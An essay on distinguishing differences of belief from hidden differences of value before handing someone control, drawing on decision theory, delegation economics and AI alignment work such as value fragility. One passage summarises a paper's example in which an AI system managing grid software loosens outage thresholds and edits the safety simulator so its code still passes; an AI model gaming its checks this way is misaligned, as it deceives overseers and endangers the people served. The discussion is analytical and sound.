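# Telling a difference of belief from a hidden difference of value before ceding control

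## The decision to cede control and the two sources of disagreement

To cede control is to give another agent the power to decide, whether for one choice, for a fixed period or permanently. People do this all the time, usually with someone whose interests don't quite match their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of investors who rely on an adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients who follow a doctor who spends less time on their case than they would like. The paper is about when people should hand decisions to AI systems.

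A harder case arises when both sides say they want the best outcome for everyone, counted impartially, but they disagree about which act will bring it about, and one asks the other to step aside. Stepping aside for the better-informed party can serve both if they differ only about the facts. But if the dispute only looks factual and they would rank the outcomes differently, whoever steps aside may lose what they cared about.

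### Why an impartial agent would step aside

In an invented example, Ada and Ben run a charitable foundation that must choose between two plans. The safe plan is worth 40 units of good. The risky plan is worth 100 if it succeeds and −50 if it fails, because failure harms people far away. Ada thinks success and failure are equally likely. She compares the plans by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The risky plan's expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25, which is less than 40, so she prefers the safe plan. Ben wants the risky plan and asks for sole control.

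Suppose Ada is an impartial maximiser, an agent that picks the act with the highest expected value, counts everyone's good equally and gives no weight to who is in charge. She therefore has reason to keep control only if she would decide better than Ben. If Ben shares her values and knows more, she should expect his choice to do more good than hers, so by her own standard she should let him choose.

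Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, give this idea an exact form. To defer to an expert, on their account, is to prefer giving that expert power of attorney: for any decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities settle it as by using your own. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, which they call total trust. Applied to Ada and Ben, the condition is

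$E_{Ada}(X \mid E_{Ben}(X) \ge t) \ge t$

for every quantity X and every threshold t, where E stands for a person's estimate. In words: if Ada learned that Ben puts some quantity at t or more, her own estimate would then be at least t. Learning that Ben values the risky plan at 70 or more, for instance, would have to bring Ada to 70 or more as well.

Herrmann and colleagues use a small bet to show where the gain comes from. The world is in state *a* or state *b*, and you think the two equally likely. You must bet on one of them, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. If you bet yourself, you expect 0 either way. Suppose an agent will give *a* a probability of 0.8 if *a* is true, and *b* a probability of 0.9 if *b* is true. You can't tell in advance which state it will find more likely, but you know it will be the true one, so letting the agent bet for you is worth 1.

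Ben's greater confidence gives Ada no reason to cede control unless she has grounds for thinking that his confidence correlates with the truth. Dorst and colleagues also describe an expert who always assigns probability 0.8 to the false state, and letting that expert bet for you is worth −1.

Even a good forecaster may deserve less control than Ben is asking for. *Local Trust*, a forum post explaining the work of Dorst and colleagues to a wider audience, points out that expertise is nearly always limited to a subject. A weather forecaster's knowledge of rain doesn't extend to your schedule. Ben may know a great deal about the risky plan, but he is asking for control of the whole foundation.

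The post also gives an example in which ceding control is good but not the best option. You think there is a 40% chance of rain. Alice is a forecaster whose forecast can be 0, 25, 75 or 100%. If you learned that her forecast was 75%, you would move to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather let her place your bets than place them yourself without knowing her forecast, but it would be best to hear her forecast, correct it and place the bets yourself. Ada could likewise ask Ben for his probability and make the decision herself. Ceding control has an advantage over asking when Ben cannot tell her what he knows, or cannot do so in time.

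*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues for letting AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. One reason it gives is that advanced AI will force choices faster than people can make them. Another is that AI systems could come to have better judgement and better character than people. The argument rests on the impartial premise that what matters is how good a society's decisions are, and that who makes them matters only so far as it affects their quality. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this premise is controversial. Anyone who thinks that having a say is valuable in itself will reject it, and will see a drawback to ceding control from the start. The essay also says that people should have strong evidence that the systems have no concealed aims before handing over control.

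### Where the argument fails

That condition is important. In the theorem of Dorst and colleagues, the expert supplies only probabilities, and the payoffs remain those of the person who defers. Nobody can cede control to a real person like Ben on those terms, because he would act on his own values as well as his information.

If the agent in the earlier bet on *a* or *b* has the same information but gains whenever you lose, it will use that information to bet on the false state every time. You are then certain to lose, so ceding to it is worth −1.

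A difference of value can matter even when the values are not opposed. On the blog EconLog (2012), the economist Bryan Caplan answered a commenter who had claimed that rule by superiors benefits everyone. Caplan replied that it can, provided the rulers understand the consequences of their choices better than the ruled do and care at least moderately about the ruled. His main example of the second condition failing is close to Ada's worry. He argues that well-informed voters who give foreigners almost no weight often support policies that do foreigners terrible harm. He offers no figures, and the point is more an illustration than a finding. A reader called Mike thought "moderately" was too weak. If one person gets 90% of decisions right and cares equally about both parties, and another gets 91% right but cares three times as much about himself, the second meets both of Caplan's conditions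 but would probably still rule worse by most moral theories.

### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) gave the two sources of disagreement the names still used today, disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Disagreement in belief concerns "how matters are truthfully to be described and explained" (*Ethics and Language*, 1944, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). Disagreement in attitude concerns what people favour or oppose. In one of Stevenson's examples, John and his mother disagree only in attitude. She doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous, and he agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway, so injury statistics will not settle their disagreement.

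Stevenson thought that ethical disputes almost always involve both disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. For example, a union and a company disagree about whether wages should rise, and perhaps also about the cost of living and the company's earnings. He argued that if they came to agree on every fact they had considered but their aims still diverged, the ethical issue would remain open. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his essay "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", attitudes also determine which beliefs are relevant to a dispute. Someone who gives no weight to distant people has little reason to argue about how badly a failed plan would hurt them.

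Stevenson used this distinction to build emotivism, a theory of morality on which moral language serves mainly to express and influence attitudes. Ada can use the distinction without adopting the theory. But Stevenson's word "attitude" is too broad for her, because it covers being for or against anything, including a plan. Ben is for the risky plan and Ada is against it, so they disagree in attitude whatever the reason. Ada needs narrower terms. She and Ben have a *belief difference* if they assign different probabilities to the outcomes of the same acts. They have a *value difference* if they would rank the outcomes differently even if they agreed on every probability.

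Either a difference of belief or a difference of value would explain Ben's disagreement with Ada. If they differ only in belief, Ben shares Ada's values but gives success a probability of 0.8, so he values the risky plan at 80 − 10 = 70. If they differ only in value, Ben agrees with Ada that the odds are even but counts the distant harm as 0, so he values the plan at 50 + 0 = 50.

| | Probability of success | Value of failure | Value of the risky plan | Choice (safe plan = 40) |
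|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.5 | −50 | 25 | Safe |
| Belief-only Ben | 0.8 | −50 | 70 | Risky |
| Value-different Ben | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | Risky |

Both Bens choose the risky plan and tell Ada that "it will probably work". If she cedes control to the first, and his estimate of 0.8 is well founded, she gets a plan worth 70 by her own values instead of the plan worth 40 that she would have chosen. If she cedes control to the second, she gets a plan worth 25 by her values.

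These are pure cases. A real Ben might differ from Ada in both belief and value, as the parties do in Stevenson's wage dispute, and two differences that are each too small to change his choice can change it together. Suppose he gives success a probability of 0.55 and counts the distant harm at half its weight. He then values the risky plan at 55 − 11.25 = 43.75 and chooses it. With only the higher probability he would value it at 32.5, and with only the halved harm at 37.5. In either case he would choose the safe plan.

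Stevenson also separated disagreement *in* attitude from disagreement *about* attitudes, which is a disagreement in belief. Whether Ben cares about distant people is a fact about Ben, so Ada can be wrong about it and can collect evidence on it. His choice of plan is weak evidence, because many pairs of beliefs and values would produce the same choice (the identification problem). Stevenson gives the example of a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. The expert may believe the move is strong, or he may be going easy on his opponent.

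### Final and instrumental values

Asking Ben what he values will not settle this either, since much of what people call their values depends on their beliefs. A value is *final* if someone holds it for its own sake and *instrumental* if they hold it for what it leads to. If Ben says "I value ambitious projects" because he thinks they help more people, his statement sounds like a difference of value but rests on a factual claim, and a poor record of such projects ought to change his mind. He holds ambition as a final value only if he would still want it after learning that it helps nobody.

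*Four Types of Disagreement*, another forum post, gives an example of one position held for different reasons. A man who rejects vegetarianism may believe that animals are not sentient. Or he may agree that they are, but hold that human convenience outweighs their suffering. Or he may want to reduce their suffering as much as any vegetarian does, but think that one shopper's purchases have little effect and that campaigners should target the farms. The post classifies this last disagreement as "strategy", but grants that it could equally be called factual. For Ada's purposes it is factual. Only the man who puts convenience first differs from the vegetarian in final values.

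The same question applies to Ada. An impartial maximiser can value control only as a means to an end. If Ada notices that she would want to keep control even if she were convinced that Ben shared her values and would decide better, then she values control for its own sake. She had not counted this among her values, and it may explain some of her doubts about Ben.

### How a value difference passes for a factual one

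A *hidden value difference* is a value difference that someone presents as a belief difference, whether by deceit or by self-deception. *Four Types of Disagreement* suggests a reason to expect this to be common: arguing about something objective is more comfortable than admitting that you simply care about different things. The post adds that people may do it without noticing. This is one writer's observation and comes with no data, but Ben's case illustrates how it could happen. Value-different Ben gives the risky plan a 0.5 chance of success, which does not justify saying it will "probably" work. He may know that and be lying, or he may have deceived himself. By his values, nothing is lost if the plan fails, which may easily lead him to feel that it will probably work.

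There is decent evidence that people can misidentify what they disagree about, even when nobody is hiding anything. Weinberger and Bradley (2020), in *Making Sense of Non-Factual Disagreement in Science*, examine several scientific disputes whose participants could not say exactly what divided them. In one, epidemiologists argue about whether consistency, a principle linking what would happen under a treatment to what researchers actually observe, is an assumption or a theorem. Weinberger and Bradley trace the dispute to a difference in research strategy, with one side starting from particular experiments and the other from idealised causal models. They see little sign that values play an important part.

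Method is a possible third source of disagreement. Almagro (2024), in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, discusses a similar case: two people dispute the safety of a vaccine because one trusts friends' anecdotes and the other trusts systematic studies. If Ada and Ben differ like this, they have a belief difference, since the method affects the decision only through the probabilities. That difference may persist even when they get new data. Almagro also describes disputes that grow out of rivalry between groups, where each side is disposed to reject whatever the other says. If Ben states a probability out of such rivalry, Ada can learn little from it about what he expects to happen.

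The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more basic objection, that facts and values are too entangled for anyone to draw a sharp line between them (Faerna, 2008, *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*). Ben's sentence, "It will probably work", gives the objection some force because it contains both a probability and a judgement about what counts as working. Ada can reduce this ambiguity by describing the outcomes in terms they both accept, such as how many people fall ill and where, and asking Ben for the probabilities of those outcomes. This removes much of the ambiguity if Ben answers truthfully. It helps less with self-deception, because if Ben has convinced himself that the probability is 0.8, he will sincerely report 0.8.

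## How closely values must match and how sure one must be

The foundation's choice suggests that an exact match in values is too strict a requirement for ceding control. No two people's values match exactly, so the requirement would let Ada refuse Ben without testing anything. If Ben agrees that the odds are even and differs only in giving the distant harm half the weight she does, he still picks the safe plan, and ceding this choice to him would not change the outcome. He would switch to the risky plan only if he gave the harm less than 0.4 of the weight that she gives it.

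### A biased expert against an unbiased guess

Delegation theory, a branch of economics, studies when a person with authority (the principal) should leave a decision to someone better informed whose aims differ (the agent). In one common model, the loss from a decision is the square of its error. Suppose the foundation also has to decide how many millions to spend on a vaccination programme. The best amount by Ada's values depends on local conditions, and missing it by *x* produces a loss of *x*², so large misses are much worse than small ones.

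Ada doesn't know the local conditions. The best she can do alone is to choose the average of the amounts that might be right. If the standard deviation of those amounts is 3, her expected loss is the variance, 9. Ben has studied the conditions and knows the best amount exactly, but he always wants to spend 2 million more than Ada would want if she knew what he knows. This is a value difference, and economists call its size the bias, *b*. If Ben decides, he misses Ada's best amount by 2 every time, at a cost of 4. She does better by ceding the decision even though she is certain that their values differ. In general, ceding to a fully informed agent beats deciding alone when

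$b^2 < \sigma^2$

where σ is the standard deviation of Ada's uncertainty. If Ben's knowledge is imperfect, the variance of his own error is added to his side. An error with a standard deviation of 2.5 would bring his cost to 4 + 6.25 = 10.25, and Ada should then decide for herself.

Some disagreement can even be an advantage if the agent still has to do the research. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) considers a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Suppose the right policy is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the president is 80% confident in one of them, and the effort of finding out for certain would lower the minister's payoff by 0.3. A minister who shares the president's opinion expects 0.8 without research. Research would gain him only 0.2, so he skips it. A minister who thinks the policies equally likely to be right would gain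 0.5, so he does the research and chooses correctly. The president, who doesn't have to make the effort, gets 1 instead of 0.8.

In Ilinov and colleagues' main model, the minister also chooses what kind of evidence to look for, and his opinions influence that choice. The best appointee then leans the same way as the president, but less strongly. They show that a suitable difference in preferences can have the same effect as a difference in beliefs. They assume that the president can observe the minister's opinions, whereas Ada cannot observe Ben's values.

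### Asking for advice and keeping a veto

Ada might prefer to ask Ben for the right amount, subtract 2 and make the decision herself. That works if he answers honestly. But if Ben expects her to subtract 2, he has a reason to add 2 more, and if she expects that, she has a reason to subtract 4. Economists call statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check *cheap talk*. *Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009), following a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, explains that the agent can credibly tell the principal only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

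Suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and about 20.4 million, which gives a standard deviation of 3. With a bias of 2, Ben can credibly tell Ada no more than whether the amount is "low", meaning below 11.2, or "high". She would then spend the middle of the interval he names, which is 10.6 for "low" and 15.8 for "high". If the right amount were exactly 11.2, Ben would want 13.2, which is midway between her two responses, so he would have no preference between the words. He prefers to say "low" when the amount is below 11.2 and "high" when it is above, so she can believe him. But the "high" interval is wide, and her expected loss after hearing his advice is still 6.25.

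The same calculation for other biases gives these expected losses:

| Ben's bias | Ben decides | Ben advises, Ada decides | Ada decides without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.25 | 9 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 9 | 9 |

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that, in general, a principal prefers ceding control to a better-informed agent over asking for his advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. A smaller conflict also makes the advice more honest, but ceding still gives the smaller loss. In the table, cutting the bias from 2 to 0.5 reduces the loss with advice from 6.25 to 1.67 and the loss from ceding from 4 to 0.25. As Foerster and Habermacher summarise the result, the decision-maker delegates to avoid losing information in communication. At a bias of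 3.5, Ben can't credibly tell Ada anything, and ceding leads to a larger loss than her own guess, so she should keep control.

Dessein found that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected utility unless the conflict is extreme, even though a veto seems to offer Ben's information without the risk. In the vaccination budget example, one reason may be that Ada knows less than Ben and can judge a proposal only by its size. She will sometimes veto a large budget that was right, and Ben will adjust his proposals towards what he thinks she will pass.

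A later paper, *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, reaches the opposite conclusion in a different model. In that model, a veto beats delegation for any feasible difference in preferences if the veto leads the agent to drop low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out and such projects are likely enough. The risky plan is closer to this case than to the budget, because Ada has an acceptable default and worries that Ben will push through a bad project. So Dessein's finding gives her little reason to give up a veto over the plan.

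Alonso extends Dessein's single-decision model to two linked decisions and finds that a principal can get franker advice about one by giving the agent control of the other, if the two decisions reinforce each other. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes the advice worse. Trading control for information is worthwhile only when the conflict of interest is mild.

### What these results assume

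To apply any of this to Ben, Ada must assume that the bias is small and known, and that the decision is bounded, so that a biased choice can do only limited damage.

The first assumption fails when the value difference is hidden. If Ada is unsure of Ben's bias, her expected loss from ceding is the average of *b*², which rare large biases dominate. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that his bias is 2 and a 10% chance that it is 12. Her expected loss from ceding is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 144 = 18, twice the loss from her own guess, even though Ben's bias is most likely 2, in which case she should cede.

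The second assumption fails when control is permanent. In the budget example, Ben overspends by 2 million however capable he is. With lasting control and more ability to shape events, he could bring about outcomes that neither of them has considered, and the squared-error model doesn't limit how much they might disagree about those outcomes.

### Value fragility

The case for demanding a near-perfect match starts from the worry that human value is "fragile", as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay. In a general form, *value fragility* is the claim that if two agents' values differ even slightly, a future that one of them optimises intensely will be worth little to the other. The claim is not limited to machines, so it could hold between two people who both describe themselves as impartial.

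Two people with impartial values can agree about ordinary choices and still disagree sharply about extreme ones. Suppose Ada wants to maximize the world's total welfare and Ben wants to maximize its average welfare. They would agree on almost everything a charitable foundation does, because curing a disease raises both. But if Ben could permanently decide how many people there will ever be, he might choose a small and very happy population, and Ada would think that nearly all the possible good had been lost.

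*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) lists everyday cases of people aiming at a simplified measure instead of what they care about, such as test scores for education or step counts for health. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective leaves out some of the things its principal values, in a world with limited resources. It gives the exact conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective endlessly makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. It also shows that the principal can do better if she can update the objective over time. Ada would lose that option if she ceded control permanently.

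In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether passing a test of similarity to human values would be enough. In their model, an agent passes the test and then optimises the world with ever greater power. They call its values catastrophic if, in the limit, the outcome is as bad as possible by human values, whichever method of optimisation it uses. In one of their examples, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which leads to a crash, at 0. An agent that agreed with them about the first three but valued the crash at 1 would cause the crash.

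The result is worse when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose the test guarantees that the agent's values are within some tolerance of human values for all but a tiny share of sampled outcomes. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic set of values will always pass, however strict the tolerance and however tiny the share. They start with human values and add a spike of approval at the worst outcome, too narrow for sampling to find reliably. So Ada cannot rule out a disastrous disagreement with Ben just because they agree on a thousand sample cases.

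Another of their models is closer to Ben's case, because the agent cares about everything that people care about and differs only in how it trades those things against each other. An AI system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on its rate of exchange between the two, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. It will not waste anything, since it always ends at a point where one good can increase only if another falls. But for every such point, including the one people like least, some rate of exchange would lead an agent to choose it.

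Cross and colleagues are clear that these proofs show only that catastrophic values exist, not how likely such values are. They call the spike "not particularly natural". To calculate a probability, they would need to assume how often training produces each possible set of values. Assuming that simpler values are more likely isn't enough, because the result depends on the formal language used to measure simplicity.

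Their informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, qualifies the claim about exact matching. A guarantee that two sets of values are close at *every* outcome does exclude the worst cases. If Ben's valuation of each outcome is always within ε of Ada's, he can overrate his favourite outcome by at most ε and underrate hers by at most ε, so his favourite is at most 2ε worse for her than her own. Even unlimited optimisation therefore requires only that Ada and Ben have no large disagreement about any outcome Ben could bring about, not that their values be identical. The post's author doubts that anyone could guarantee this in practice, because a small local change in someone's values can break it.

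How much Ben can do with control matters as well as what he wants. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximise a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and argue that the danger comes from competence. In their example, a utility company has an AI system manage the software of a power grid, and rewards it for few outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It also edits the simulator so that the code still passes, and an incompetent system could have done neither.

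They prove that under certain conditions a designer would need to supply a prohibitive amount of information to make such an objective safe for a very capable agent. They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that an objective containing only a little information about the designer's preferences can still do better than an uninformed policy if the agent optimises it only weakly. The first theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, though an extension allows for groups of similar outcomes. This assumption describes Ben poorly, because if he cares about people in one distant village, Ada has some reason to think he cares about people in the next.

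Ada could accept all of these theorems and still doubt that Ben's permanent control would be a disaster. Value fragility yields that conclusion only with further premises:

- *The difference lasts.* Ada and Ben might disagree now but come to hold the same values after enough reflection. They might also drift further apart.
- *Ben optimises hard.* Someone who settles for a good outcome may stay within the range where both sets of values agree. Cross and colleagues recommend research on "quantilizers", AI designs that pick from a top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. Mild optimisation is less reassuring when the difference in values is large.
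- *His values call for everything.* If Ben gets nearly all of what he wants from a small share of resources, or if he believes he must keep his promises and respect other people's choices, he may leave room for much of what Ada values.
- *Nobody else can check him.* Other people with power might stop him from going to extremes. This may not help Ada much if none of them shares her values either, since a future divided among several people could still contain little that she cares about.

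None of these premises is certain, and I can't see how the theorems alone would give Ada a probability for any of them. But the theorems do justify treating the possible loss from permanent control as very large, which changes how sure she must be.

### The threshold for ceding control

Let *p* be Ada's probability that Ben's values differ from hers, *G* what she gains by ceding if he shares them, and *L* what she loses by ceding if he does not. Ceding has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which rearranges to

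$\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{G}{L}$

The left side is the odds of a value difference. Ada should cede if those odds are below the gain divided by the loss.

In the choice between the two plans, if Ben shares Ada's values and is right about the odds, ceding to him gets her a plan worth 70 instead of 40, a gain of 30. If his values differ from hers, she gets a plan worth 25, a loss of 15. Ada may therefore cede as long as the odds that his values differ are below 30 to 15, or two to one, which means she may cede even if she thinks the probability that they differ is almost 2/3.

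That assumes that a Ben who shares her values is always right. Suppose he is right only half the time, and Ada's own estimate is right the other half. Ceding to him then gains 30 half the time and loses 15 half the time, an average gain of 7.5. The odds must now be below 7.5/15 = 0.5, and the limit on *p* falls to 1/3. Ceding this choice is therefore worthwhile only if there is more than a 1/3 chance that Ben both shares her values and is right.

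Both Bens would choose the risky plan, so for this one choice ceding control amounts to taking Ben's advice, and Ada could just as well approve the plan herself. The difference matters when Ben will also make choices that neither of them has foreseen.

Ceding control for longer doesn't automatically require more certainty. Over 200 choices like this one, Ada could lose 3,000 or gain 6,000, so the limit would still be 2/3. It falls only if the loss grows faster than the gain. Value fragility is one reason to expect that. Another is that Ada can cede one decision at a time. If she would get most of the benefit of Ben's knowledge that way, giving him permanent control adds little to the gain and exposes her to the whole loss.

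Suppose permanent control would gain Ada 30 and could lose her 3,000. The odds of a value difference must then be below 30/3,000 = 0.01, or a probability of about 1%. The 3,000 is invented, and the limit is sensitive to it. With a possible loss of 300, the limit would be about 9%. The loss doesn't have to be certain either. If Ada thinks a value difference would have a 10% chance of losing her 30,000 and would otherwise lose her nothing, the expected loss is the same 3,000.

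### What the tests have to achieve

Ada can use this limit to work out how strong her evidence must be. The *likelihood ratio* of a test result is how many times more probable the result is if values are shared than if they differ. By Bayes' theorem, her new odds of a value difference are her old odds divided by that ratio. If she starts with a 20% probability that Ben's values differ, her odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. To bring them down to 0.01, she needs a combined likelihood ratio of 0.25/0.01 = 25.

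| What Ben would control | Gain if values are shared | Loss if they differ | Highest acceptable probability of a value difference | Ratio needed from a 20% starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice, Ben always right | 30 | 15 | 67% | None |
| One choice, Ben right half the time | 7.5 | 15 | 33% | None |
| Everything, permanently | 30 | 3,000 | 1% | 25 |

For the single choice, Ada's starting odds of a value difference are already low enough that she can cede without testing Ben. For permanent control, she needs a ratio of 25, which is demanding. Even if a test passed everyone who shared her values, it could pass no more than 4% of people with different values. If it passed only 90% of those who shared her values, the limit would be 3.6%. She could reach 25 with several independent tests, since their ratios multiply. The ratio she needs also depends on her starting odds, and would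 be 100 if she thought a value difference as likely as not.

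## Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from values

Ada's most obvious evidence is Ben's record. She could list every plan he has backed or rejected and work out which beliefs and values would explain his choices.

She learns very little from one choice, but she can learn more by varying the alternatives. Suppose she improves the safe plan until Ben can't decide between the two, which happens when the safe plan is worth 70. That rules out value-different Ben, who would have abandoned the risky plan once the safe one was worth more than 50. It doesn't rule out a Ben who ignores the distant harm and gives success a probability of 0.7, since 0.7 × 100 is also 70. That Ben would give up nothing to reduce the harm that failure would cause, so she could rule him out if Ben were willing to give something up for that. Each new question can rule out some explanations, but no question of this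 kind can rule out one family of them.

### The identification problem

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of states and acts. A *state* is a way the world might be, such as "the risky plan would succeed if tried". An *act* leads to some outcome in each state. Let *m*(*s*) be the probability a person gives to state *s*, and let *u*ₛ(*x*) be the utility of outcome *x* to that person if *s* is the true state. The subscript allows for *state-dependent utility*: the same outcome may be worth more to the person in one state than in another. The person ranks each act *f* by its expected utility,

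$\sum_s m(s)\,u_s(f(s))$

Now take any other belief *m*′ that gives every state a probability above zero, which economists call a full-support belief. Multiply the utilities in each state by *m*(*s*)/*m*′(*s*). Then

$\sum_s m'(s)\cdot\frac{m(s)}{m'(s)}\,u_s(f(s)) = \sum_s m(s)\,u_s(f(s))$

because *m*′ cancels. Every act gets the same score as before, so the new beliefs and utilities predict the same choices as the old ones, including choices that nobody has yet offered. This is the identification problem in the form given by the economist Elias Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*.

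Ada can use the formula to construct a twin for belief-only Ben, who gives success a probability of 0.8. The twin gives it 0.5, so he has to value everything in the success state 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as much as Ben does, and everything in the failure state 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as much. That includes the safe plan, so its value to him depends on whether the risky plan would have worked.

| | Probability of success | Risky plan, if it would succeed / fail | Safe plan, if the risky one would succeed / fail | Expected value: risky / safe |
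|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-only Ben | 0.8 | 100 / −50 | 40 / 40 | 70 / 40 |
| His twin | 0.5 | 160 / −20 | 64 / 16 | 70 / 40 |

An ordinary bias could produce the twin's odd-looking values. Perhaps local conditions determine both whether the risky plan would work and whom the foundation's money reaches, so that everything the foundation does affects people nearby in good conditions and people far away in bad ones. If Ben then gave distant people a quarter of the weight he gives his neighbours, he would have the twin's values.

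No choice between plans can help Ada tell these two apart, because they would always choose alike. The likelihood ratio of any record of their choices is therefore exactly 1, and her odds do not change. She could infer Ben's probabilities from his choices if she could assume that he is impartial and counts a unit of good equally in every state, but his impartiality is what she is trying to establish.

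### The insurance example

The standard illustration comes from letters between the game theorist Robert Aumann and the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are a common foundation for subjective probability. In Tsakas's version, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may or may not recover within a year. His wife can buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She is indifferent between buying it and not. What probability does she give to his recovery?

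If she buys the insurance, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000, after the premium, if he does not. She loves her husband and would enjoy money more if she could spend it with him. Let *r* be how many times more a dollar is worth to her if he recovers. If her utility is proportional to money within each state, her indifference means that

$P(\text{recovery})\times r\times 10{,}000 = P(\text{paralysis})\times 90{,}000$

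and so her probability of recovery is 9/(9 + *r*).

| How many times more a dollar is worth if he recovers | Her probability of recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 10% |

In Tsakas's story, she actually believes he has a 10% chance of recovering. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her whether or not he recovered would conclude that she put the chance at 90%.

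Savage's theory makes that assumption. In the correspondence he conceded the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that experimental economists usually make the same assumption for simplicity.

Sometimes the choices show that the assumption is wrong. If the wife were eager to take gambles if her husband recovered but neutral about risk if he did not, no single utility function for money would fit both states. In the main example she is neutral about risk in both states, so a single function fits both. As Tsakas points out, this fit is no evidence that a dollar is worth the same to her in each state.

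Some early theorists thought it didn't matter which pair in the table was correct, since all of them make the same predictions about what the wife will buy. Tsakas replies that people often want someone's beliefs for purposes other than predicting that person's choices. An investor asks a property expert about future house prices to guide her own investment, not to learn whether the expert will buy a house. Ada is in the investor's position, because she would combine Ben's probabilities with her own values. The risky plan is worth 70 to her on belief-only Ben's probabilities, but only 25 on the twin's.

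### April and Autumn

A forum post, *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, gives an example in which a change of belief and a change of values have the same effect. April and Autumn are billionaires who give money to charity. Both used to think that AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, had a 0.001% chance of working. At the time, they also thought success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected benefit was therefore 100,000 lives, fewer than they could save by funding a malaria charity.

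Both have since switched to funding alignment. April now thinks the research is 10% likely to work. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001%, but moral arguments about future generations have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now expects the research to do as much good as saving a billion lives, so they make the same donation. The post concludes that nobody could tell from their behaviour which of them had changed her beliefs and which had changed her values.

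That is true of this donation, but probably not of everything they might fund. Suppose they agree that a project has a 0.01% chance of preventing an asteroid strike that would destroy the same future as an AI catastrophe. April would value the project at a million lives and keep funding alignment, while Autumn would value it at 10 billion and switch. To match April's choices in every case, Autumn would have to value everything, including malaria nets, at 10,000 times what April does in worlds where alignment research would work, and at slightly less than April does in all other worlds. Hardly anyone has values like that. Most real differences in value show up in some choice, so Ada has reason to look for the choices that would reveal Ben's values, but a foundation's records may not contain those choices.

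Some people deliberately adjust probabilities to stand in for utilities. According to the same post, professional traders often price financial products as if losses were more likely than they really are, because this accounts for their dislike of losses and simplifies the mathematics. Anyone who read their formulas as forecasts would mistake that dislike for pessimism.

### When the agent may also reason badly

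The twin always chooses what is best given his beliefs and values. Real people make mistakes, and allowing for them gives Ada even more possible explanations. Ben may have backed the risky plan because he thinks it will work, because he doesn't care about the harm, or because he miscalculated.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem because some AI systems try to learn what people want by watching what they do. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They then divide the person into a *reward function R* and a *planner p*. The reward function scores actions in each state and represents what the person wants. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A division fits if the planner, given that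 reward function, produces the observed behaviour π, written *p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof is almost trivial, because one can choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π, the person's full policy. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do, so more observation cannot help.

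Scientists with too many hypotheses usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a division's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove that, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, some absurd divisions are among the simplest that fit. In one of these, Ben wants nothing and backs risky plans purely out of habit. In another, he wants only to do whatever he is doing at that moment, so he always succeeds.

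They also prove that reversing both the reward function and the planner in any sensible division gives another division that is about as simple. If the record fits a Ben who wants to do good and plans well, it also fits a Ben who wants to do harm but plans so badly that he does good instead. The two behave alike as long as their planning stays the same. But if Ada gave Ben control and a team of analysts to correct his mistakes, the well-meaning Ben would do more good, while the other would succeed in doing harm.

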